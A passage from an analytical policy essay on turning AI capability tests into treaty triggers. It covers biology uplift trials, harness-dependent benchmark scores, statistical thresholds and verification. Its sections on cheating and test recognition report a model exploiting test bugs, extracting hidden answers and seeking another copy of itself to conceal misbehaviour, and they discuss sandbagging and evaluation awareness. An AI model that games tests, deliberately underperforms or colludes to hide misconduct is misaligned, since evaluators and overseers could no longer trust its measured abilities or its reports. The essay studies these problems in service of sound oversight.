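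Testers also have to decide what a participant must do to succeed, such as write a convincing plan, complete one laboratory task, or complete a series of tasks. A model may help much more with the plan than with the series.

A test's result also depends on which safeguards are on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model that the company released in two forms in September. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, refuses certain tasks in biology, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A treaty rule on public release should probably rely on tests with the public safeguards on, but a rule on protecting a model from theft needs tests with them off, because a thief could remove them.

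### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best evidence on uplift comes from a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (software that blocks dangerous requests) switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked independently on five laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen, and the assessors did not know which group had produced which sample.

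Four of the people with models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. Chance could easily produce this difference. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete the tasks with models and 12% without.

Finer measurements suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. This analysis deserves some caution because they added it afterwards, when so few people had finished.

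The reasons the models helped so little affect what to expect from newer ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, who said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND later analysed the participants' conversations. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that they found the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

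Uplift could rise quickly as models become more accurate if wrong advice was the main problem, but it should rise more slowly if the main problem was a lack of hands-on skill. The trial can't show which it was, and no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026. Tests with newer models have mostly been written exercises. In 2026, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans with and without AI. The plans written with AI scored higher, though the graders did not consider even the best plan fully viable.

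### How many people a test needs

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with about 76 people per group and a success rate of about 6%, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result." Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a measure called statistical power.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

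n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317.

A trial would therefore need about 320 people per group, or 640 in all, roughly four times as many as took part. Testing only for an improvement, as Hong and colleagues did, rather than for a change in either direction would lower the requirement to about 250 per group. Even with 320 per group, the trial would miss one in five models that really doubled success.

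The number is so large because success was so rare. A trial would need about 1,500 people per group to detect a 1.42-fold increase from a 6.6% success rate, but about 80 per group to detect the same relative increase from 50%. A treaty test could need fewer participants if it counted partial steps, which more people complete, but it would then be a weaker guide to whether anyone could finish the whole job.

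Whether a treaty restricts a model can also depend on who carries the burden of proof. Suppose the treaty covers models that at least double novices' success on a typical task. If inspectors must show that a model meets this threshold, the treaty would not restrict the models in the 2025 trial, because the estimate was 1.42 and the interval included the possibility of no effect. If developers must show that their models fall below the threshold, the treaty would restrict the same models, because the interval reaches 2.62. A developer therefore benefits from a small, inconclusive trial when inspectors carry the burden, and has a reason to pay for a large one when it carries the burden itself.

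A treaty that places duties on particular models would also need separate results for each one. The 2025 trial didn't provide these, since participants could switch between models from three companies and got access to new ones partway through. A treaty body couldn't easily reuse novices, because they would have gained experience from the first trial. Testing ten new models a year one at a time would take 6,400 people. Testing them together against a shared control group would reduce that to 3,520, but every developer would have to wait for the same start date.

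The time these trials take is a bigger obstacle than their cost. METR (2026), an evaluation group that took part in the trial, says it cost $1.9 million and needed four staff for over a year. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government funding, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, so a government could afford repeated trials. But four frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. A developer that had to wait for such a trial before each release would be many months behind one that didn't.

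METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each model in between. The trials would show whether the quicker tests are still reliable. This plan depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do once they have published its weights. A treaty that adopted the plan would therefore need a stricter rule for open-weight models, such as requiring a completed trial before release.

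### Quicker tests and expert judgement

The quickest proxy test is a set of questions, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices using models 28%, and the latest models on their own 55% to 61%. A treaty laboratory could easily repeat such a test for every model.

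Two of these figures make it hard to treat the test as a simple measure of uplift. The novices scored higher than the experts, but this does not mean they had become better virologists. The models also did about twice as well on their own as they did when novices used them, so the novices got much less from the models than the models could provide.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). A blog critique, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy was only about 17% with models and 5% without, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. Most participants also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

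The on-screen study and the laboratory trial both used models from mid-2025, but their intervals don't overlap. The lower limit of the on-screen estimate is 2.63, and the upper limit of the laboratory estimate is 2.62. The studies measured different things, and a treaty threshold of "twofold uplift" would have covered these models in the on-screen test but probably not in the laboratory trial.

| Method | With models | Without models | Main weakness as a trigger |
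|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 55–61% (models alone) | 22% (experts) | Leaves out the user |
| On-screen trial of novices | About 17% | About 5% | No physical work |
| Forecast of the laboratory trial | 27% | 12% | Far too high in this case |
| Laboratory trial of novices | 5.2% | 6.6% | Slow, and needs hundreds of people |

The question-based tests, like the easier cyber tests, were mainly useful while models did badly on them. METR notes that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so these benchmarks can no longer rule out a danger by themselves.

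Experts can consider factors that no test covers, such as how hard it is to obtain materials. But they overestimated both how many novices would succeed in the 2025 trial and how much the models would help. Although one bad forecast doesn't discredit expert judgement in general, it suggests that a panel's opinion would be a weak basis for restricting another country's product, particularly if that country could appoint its own panel.

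Until recently, companies had little other evidence to rely on. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported a controlled trial with people. The groups in that trial had 8 to 10 members, who spent up to two days writing a plan.

### The companies' thresholds

Despite these difficulties, the developers in the Frontier Model Forum have arrived at roughly the same threshold. A model reaches it if it gives people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help than other resources do in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift".

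The Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves how much uplift is significant. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or stronger safeguards, because information alone does not provide a laboratory or dangerous materials. A vague threshold is easier to accept when it imposes such a modest duty.

Anthropic has two chemical and biological (CB) levels, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the company's policy, describes a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon.

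In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

The only large laboratory trial found no significant uplift for novices, but the models that a company treats as dangerous in novices' hands are about a year newer than the ones in the trial. Companies have also tended to add safeguards once they could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. A company can act on a suspicion because it binds only itself. A government asked to restrict its own country's leading model would want stronger evidence, so a treaty that copied CB-1 couldn't be expected to produce the same results.

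CB-2 is harder to test. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define in novel research than in established work. Laboratories would also have to keep much of the test material secret. The decision about whether a model crosses CB-2 therefore depends heavily on a few specialists, whose conclusions can be hard to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model did not cross CB-2. These statements are compatible because a model can help a team of experts without replacing any of them, but a rival government might not accept the distinction.

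Anthropic has moved away from strict thresholds. According to *Section 2* of an unofficial guide to its evaluations, the policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may well produce better decisions inside a company, but a treaty needs an event that both sides can recognise, and outsiders would find it hard to check a developer's overall assessment.

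### A ban based on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 restricts biological agents according to their purpose, without using capability thresholds. States may not develop, produce or keep agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease. A state can therefore legally keep an agent for vaccine research but not for a weapons programme.

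The Convention defines what it prohibits by intent and has no list of forbidden techniques that could go out of date. In *The INTENT Framework* (2025), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, considers this definition resilient enough to cope with future technology. Unlike a fixed capability threshold, a ban on using any model to make a biological weapon would not become outdated as models improve, and it is arguably already law for the Convention's members.

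An inspector can't observe a purpose as directly as a tester can measure a score. NTI says the treaty's critical weakness is the difficulty of proving intent and the resulting lack of a verification mechanism. The Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. Governments have been reluctant to let inspectors into their laboratories. Georgetown Security Studies Review explains that weapons work is often indistinguishable from legitimate research, and that inspections could expose proprietary technology.

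Some governments want to change this. In 2022, 185 countries agreed to set up a working group on compliance and verification, according to Longterm Wiki. In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that he would help enforce the Convention with an AI verification system (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Such a system might find suspicious patterns in shipments or publications, but it would still have to infer what a laboratory's work was for.

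A purpose rule also gives a developer no guidance before anyone has misused its model. The model has no purpose that an inspector could examine, and most people who ask it about viruses want to cure or study disease. An uplift criterion could provide that guidance by determining when a government must require safeguards, while the Convention continues to forbid the weapons.

### Is an agreement realistic?

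In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) argues that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are unrealistic. Governments would first have to see the same threat and agree that it needs attention. The Cuban Missile Crisis had that effect for nuclear weapons, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. They would also have to keep the talks small, although Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to join the United States and China. In Lewis's view, China believes it can manage the risk without pausing development, and might negotiate mainly to slow American progress.

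He also doubts that AI changes the danger much, because biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and may infect the attacker. This argument is less convincing. The risk of infection may deter a government but is less likely to deter a terrorist who is willing to die. Lewis says nobody has used such a weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, but Japan attacked Chinese cities with them in the 1940s, and anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. And if only about 6% of novices could finish even a simplified set of tasks, making a weapon is not easy for everyone.

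His political argument is stronger, though it has weakened slightly since August, when he wrote that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. The two governments announced their dialogue a month later. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, has published an argument that the two countries increasingly need to cooperate on the biological risks of open models.

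The best reply to Lewis is that nearly all states, including the United States, China and Russia, have already accepted the ban on biological weapons. Negotiators could start from that ban, whereas on political bias they would have to agree on what is wrong before they could measure it. Article IV of the Convention also requires each party to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory, and Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to stop private groups from acquiring them. Governments could therefore present a duty to test models for uplift, and to restrict access to those that provide it, as a way to meet their existing obligations. Lewis wants governments to ask what existing agreements such as the Convention lack, so he might object less to this approach than to a new treaty.

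The reply is more convincing for uplift to novices than for uplift to experts. Neither the United States nor China gains anything if an amateur can make a known pathogen, so a threshold like CB-1 would mostly restrict people whom both governments want to stop. A threshold like CB-2 would cover models that help skilled, well-funded teams, and both governments employ such teams in their biodefence programmes. States also accepted the Convention more readily because it had no inspectors, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would let anyone test their companies' models.

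Even if a threshold were limited to novices, a country could propose a baseline that favored its own models. Lewis says China used a similar tactic in conventional arms talks, where it took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. If the control group could use every model already on the market, a Chinese open model that trailed the best American ones by six months would show almost no uplift, while each new American frontier model might still show some. Both would count if the control group could use only the tools of 2021.

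## How a test result becomes a treaty trigger

A government that can choose the baseline for an uplift trial can influence whether a treaty covers its own models, even if it measures everything honestly. Similar choices come up whenever testers turn a score into a legal duty. Suppose a treaty makes governments notify their partners, and make developers guard a model against theft, once the model can break into a company's network on its own. Before that duty can begin, somebody has to take six steps:

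1. Choose a proxy test, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one.
2. Fix the elicitation, including the tools and prompts the model gets.
3. Run the test a set number of times and score each run.
4. Work out how far chance could have moved the result.
5. Compare the result with the threshold.
6. Start the duty.

The fifth step is mechanical, but the others require judgement, so capability-based criteria contain contested judgements just as tests of bias do. However, two governments that disagree about a cyber score are probably arguing about method, and more testing can settle part of that argument, whereas two that disagree about a bias score may want different answers from the model.

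### One model, two scores

Published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much the set-up can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by playing. The games are harmless, but a treaty on general capability could use a similar test as its proxy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two top scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

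The gap comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when a game runs long.

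If a treaty set its threshold at 80%, Astra would fall well below it in the standard harness and well above it in the adapter. More computation would not close the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had argued for its own settings before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, therefore had to work out each game from scratch at every turn. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condensed old moves instead of deleting them, its score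 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company recommends that testers use the same settings as its products.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparison between companies, and because a truly general system should be able to cope with it. It now reports both results, but a treaty has to specify which score counts.

For a safety treaty, OpenAI's position seems stronger, since the parties care about what people can get a model to do. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a real user would have little reason to prefer the standard harness. But ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, and a joint laboratory that used the adapter would depend on software from the company it was testing.

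OpenAI's interest could also reverse. A high score on a puzzle benchmark is good publicity, so the company has a reason to ask for a generous set-up. If a high score led to inspections, the company would have a reason to argue that only the standard set-up is fair. Negotiators could reduce this problem by requiring tests with both set-ups and counting the higher score.

Comparisons over time can mislead for the same reason. TNW reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that its own launch coverage did too. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The true increase was still very large, but a government could deliberately make the same faulty comparison to exaggerate a rival's progress.

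Even "human level" needs a definition. ARC Prize says people can solve all the environments, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be right, because the score measures how few actions a player needs, and a person who finishes slowly loses points. Astra's 62.7% would exceed a human-level threshold set at the average tester's score and miss one set at 100%. (The comparison is rough, since OpenAI was discussing the public games and Astra's score comes from a separate set.)

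A near-perfect score also doesn't prove that a model has the capability the test stands for. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-like intelligence. If a treaty had used ARC-AGI-3 as its only proxy for such intelligence, Astra's result would have triggered it, even though the test's designers consider that result insufficient.

### When the model cheats

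Scoring can be as contentious as the set-up. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests' contents. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

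METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't regard any of these three estimates as a robust measurement.

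A treaty with a 40-hour threshold would have covered the model under two of the scoring rules and exempted it under the third. A model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can do the programming, so it seems right to count the run as a failure if the threshold is for automated research. If the threshold is for exploit discovery, breaking into the test environment is itself evidence of the dangerous ability, and scoring it as zero would make no sense. Leaving out the disputed runs avoids choosing between these two rules, but it loses the most information when a model cheats on the hardest tasks.

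METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories using the same scoring rule could therefore get different results if one told the model more clearly what it was not allowed to do.

METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This approach was probably sensible, but it would be harder to accept in a treaty, where a Chinese laboratory might use the same kind of reasoning to clear a Chinese model based on scores the developer had supplied.

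### Who would choose

Someone in a treaty system would have to choose between 62.7% and 99.9%, or between 11 hours and 270 hours. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a high score. Its government may want to protect a national champion, and a rival government may want to slow the developer down. METR is a non-governmental evaluator, but its confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

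*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports expert views on who should decide. Of the 379 experts invited to respond to 98 statements in September and October 2024, 166 took part. Most invitations went to an expert network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the rest to AI researchers outside it. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

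| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| State actors should verify it | 0.89 |
| AI companies should verify it | 0.79 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
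| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |

The participants wanted outsiders to be able to check thresholds but were much less keen on expressing them as numbers, and about a third were neutral about using numbers. These preferences conflict, since a threshold without a number is harder for an outsider to check. Private-sector participants were less worried than the others that weak model evaluations would make capability thresholds hard to use (0.67 against 1.46).

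The survey is a better guide to Western expert opinion than to what rival states would accept. Nearly half of those who gave a location were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the published breakdown has no separate figure for China. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that asking about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The most popular choice to verify results was an accredited third party, which somebody has to accredit. A government can do that within its own country, but in an agreement between the United States and China, both would want a say, so a dispute over scoring could turn into one over who is appointed to verify the results.

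The best time to set the rules for a test is probably before anyone knows the scores. Negotiators could agree on the harness, the treatment of cheating and the number of runs for each test, and publish these rules before the next models arrive. They won't foresee everything, but a state that objects to a rule before the test is less likely to be doing so because of its own model's result.

### Allowing for chance

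Even with perfect agreement on method, a small test leaves room for luck. Take AISI's simulated network attack, which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 runs and a later version in 6. If k runs out of n succeed, the measured rate is p̂ = k/n, and the Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With z = 1.96, the interval contains the true rate in roughly 95% of repeated tests. The interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The intervals overlap a good deal, so these runs alone are weak evidence that the later version was better.

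If the treaty threshold is 50%, the drafters can compare it with the measured rate, the upper end of the interval, or the lower end.

| The duty begins if... | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Fewest successes in 10 that start the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| the measured rate is at least 50% | No | Yes | 5 |
| the upper end is at least 50% | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| the lower end is at least 50% | No | No | 9 |

A treaty could describe any of the three rules as "a success rate of 50%", yet one of them requires 2 successes and another requires 9. The upper-end rule makes it less likely that a dangerous model is missed, but it would also cover a model with a true success rate of only 20% in about 62% of tests. The lower-end rule protects developers from false alarms, but it would miss a model with a true rate of 80% about 62% of the time.

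More runs bring the rules closer together. The number needed for a margin of m either way, at a true rate near 50%, is about

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / m².

A margin of 10 percentage points requires about 96 runs. With 96 runs, the duty starts at 39 successes (41%) under the upper-end rule and at 58 (60%) under the lower-end rule. Halving the margin to 5 points would take about 384 runs, which is expensive for long tasks but still far easier than recruiting hundreds of novices for an uplift trial.

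The treaty would also have to count every run. A model with a true success rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of scoring below 50% in a single ten-run test. If its developer can take the test three times and submit the lowest score, the chance rises to about 42%.

The interval covers only chance variation between runs in one set-up, however many runs the testers do. Running Astra a thousand times in the standard harness would not have revealed the 99.9%. METR's three results for Sol show the same limitation, since the 71-hour estimate lies outside the interval METR calculated when it counted cheating as failure. Similarly, 96 attacks on one simulated network show how well a model attacks that network, and its success rate might differ on another.

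A wide interval is good enough when a model is far from the threshold. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR still called the model a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because nothing important about its design or training had changed. If a treaty threshold is 40 hours, it doesn't matter whether a model's true figure is one hour or six. A treaty could therefore start with a smaller test and require the full 96 runs only when the first interval includes the threshold.

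### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model performs as well in the test as it would elsewhere. That assumption can fail if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to detect that it is being tested. Unusual file names, an artificial network or an overly neat task may reveal the test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging could arise during training without anyone intending it, or a developer could train it in, for example by teaching a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

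If a model recognises a share q of its test runs and fails those deliberately, a true success rate of p appears as

p_measured = (1 − q) × p.

A model that could succeed 70% of the time, but recognises 40% of the runs as tests and deliberately fails those, would score about 42% and stay below a 50% threshold. More runs would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 70%.

METR recently found evidence for the first half of this problem when it observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Neither shows that Sol held back its abilities in a test, and the cheating METR detected would have raised its score.

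METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But if the next model misbehaves much less, it may be safer or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot distinguish between these, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

A capability test relies on the model being truthful in one narrow sense, which is that its performance reflects its actual ability. Testers don't need it to give correct answers about history or politics. Governments can agree on this kind of honesty far more easily than on political truth, since China and the United States both want to know whether an agent can break into a network. The difficulty is detecting when a model's performance misrepresents its ability.

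High scores are more trustworthy than low ones in this respect, because a model that really completes a 32-step attack must be able to do it, while a model that fails may be unable or unwilling. This supports the upper-end rule, or at least a rule that a low score alone cannot release a developer from its duties. It is also a reason to give testers more than the finished product. METR received Sol's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model, and it praised OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. A treaty could accept a low score only if the developer gave testers this access and avoided such training. Otherwise, inspectors would treat the model as over the threshold.

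### Response levels or a fixed line

Some Chinese experts doubt that a fixed threshold makes sense when the technology moves this fast. Liu Chong directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* summarises the *South China Morning Post*'s report of the proposal Liu made in September 2026, just after the White House summit.

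Liu argues that AI is developing too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He wants a system in which the level of response changes with the risk, instead of abstract red lines. The United States and China would first agree on a common language for AI risks, then build trust before attempting comprehensive rules. They wouldn't have to share model parameters or core technology, or adopt the same industrial policy. The arrangement should be able to survive worsening technological competition between them.

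The common language would have to include answers to some hard questions that Liu raises: how much autonomous behaviour counts as dangerous, which actions by a model count as a security incident, and at what point a developer should slow or stop training as the risk grows. Answering the last question means setting a threshold. A system of response levels still needs thresholds to separate one level from the next.

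Each line matters less when there are several levels. With one red line, a single lucky run can determine whether a company may release its most valuable product, whereas with several levels it might determine only whether the company must report the model a few months earlier. The three rules for chance could each trigger a different duty. If the upper end of the interval reaches 50%, the developer must notify the other parties and run more tests. If the measured rate reaches 50%, it must also protect the model against theft. If the lower end reaches 50%, it must also restrict release. A result of 3 in 10 would then require notification and more tests, and 6 in 10 would also require protection against theft.

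Both countries have some experience grading risks or responses. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (郑, 2026) describes how China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 grades risks by how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution applied a similar idea to the planned incident channel when she told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or comparable infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Her comment implies that officials could handle lesser incidents.

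One reason to use bright lines is that a flexible system gives more discretion to the people running it. If the response depends on an overall assessment of risk, the government whose company is in the lead can always argue that the risk has not yet changed enough. With a fixed line, that government must either say openly that the company's model is over the line or dispute a particular result. Other states, journalists and the company's own employees can then see which it has done. A line drawn in advance also gives developers time to prepare and is harder to shift gradually.

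Experts seem willing to attach tougher consequences to red lines, which Schuett and colleagues defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds. Their participants agreed fairly strongly that companies should pause development and deployment after crossing a red line (1.27), and less strongly that they should pause after exceeding an ordinary capability threshold without adequate safeguards (0.83). Participants also wanted several tiers of capability threshold (0.90), so many of them evidently saw no conflict between tiers and red lines. Their average response on whether estimated risk should lead to a strict rule against deployment was exactly zero.

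Liu's criticism is strongest against a red line without a test, such as a ban on "dangerous autonomy", and weaker against one with a named test and a fixed number of runs. A red line of the second kind can be wrong or out of date, but it is at least clear. Fixed thresholds between response levels would keep most of that clarity and still limit the damage from a bad measurement. Thresholds that shift with each new joint assessment would require much more trust than the two governments have now.

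Some Americans recommend a sequence similar to Liu's. Brookings proposes regular exchanges about assessing and reducing the risks of AI models, with red lines and release restrictions perhaps added once confidence-building has restored some trust. The politics may be moving a little faster. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying on 20 November that he and President Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", although China's record of the meeting adds little detail. Ten days earlier, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, Treasury Secretary Bessent had described the dialogue without committing to limit AI development.

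Liu's proposal also reflects national interests. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed and outsiders worry about what those models can do. That may be reasonable, but it would place most of the early burden on the American side. American negotiators would probably ask for the same disclosures about unreleased Chinese models.

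### Changing the threshold later

Whichever approach the parties choose, they will have to revise the numbers. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), meaning frequently updated. They also wanted companies to test at regular intervals (1.41) and with each new version (1.30).

Because renegotiating a whole treaty each time would be impractical, drafters usually put technical details in an annex or a separate schedule that the parties can change by a simpler procedure. The parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used such a procedure to tighten its limits. The Protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties decided on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they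 brought the date forward to 1996.

They did this through "adjustments", which normally take effect six months after the parties receive formal notice and need no ratification. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The result binds every party, including those that voted against it. In practice, the parties have relied on consensus.

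An adjustment can tighten the controls on a chemical that the Protocol already covers, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, for example, and the United States didn't ratify it until 2022. The same limit would make sense for an AI treaty. A technical body could change the pass mark on a test for exploit discovery or replace the test, but covering a new capability such as persuasion would require ratification. Governments would then know which capabilities they had agreed to cover, even if the pass marks later changed.

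Six months is quick for a treaty adjustment to take effect, but at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in that time. Tests also become outdated quickly. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Astra scored 62.7%, so a test that was too hard for one model was becoming too easy for a successor. The treaty body would need to have the next test ready before models passed the current one.

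The voting rule would be harder to copy. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on a matter this important to their security, so each would probably insist on a veto. A government could then block an update when its own leading model was about to cross the new threshold. To prevent this, drafters could have each test expire after a year and a harder one replace it automatically, unless the parties agreed by consensus to stop the change.

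The parties to an agreement would also have to decide whether a new threshold applies to older models. New tools can make an old model more capable, so a model that passed in January might fail in June without any change to the model itself. A developer that still runs the model on its own servers can retest and restrict it. Developers can't restrict an open model after release, so the threshold in force on its release date is in practice the final one.

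## Defection and what can be verified

A government that has agreed to a threshold and a procedure for updating it can still break the agreement, openly or in secret. A government can also defect by staying outside the agreement to gain from other countries' restraint. Secret violations are the hardest to deal with because the other parties keep restraining themselves until they find out.

### When cheating pays

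Suppose a secret violation, such as training a model above an agreed limit, gains a state G if nobody detects it and costs the state L if somebody does. Let q be the chance of timely detection, meaning detection early enough for the other parties to respond before the violator has secured its advantage. The expected value of cheating is (1 − q)G − qL. If compliance counts as zero, the state does at least as well by complying when

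q ≥ G / (G + L).

If a state gains G = 3 by cheating undetected and loses L = 1 if caught, the chance of detection must be at least 75% to deter it, whereas 25% is enough if G = 1 and L = 3. Negotiators who can't improve inspections can therefore still make compliance more attractive by raising the penalty or reducing the gain from cheating.

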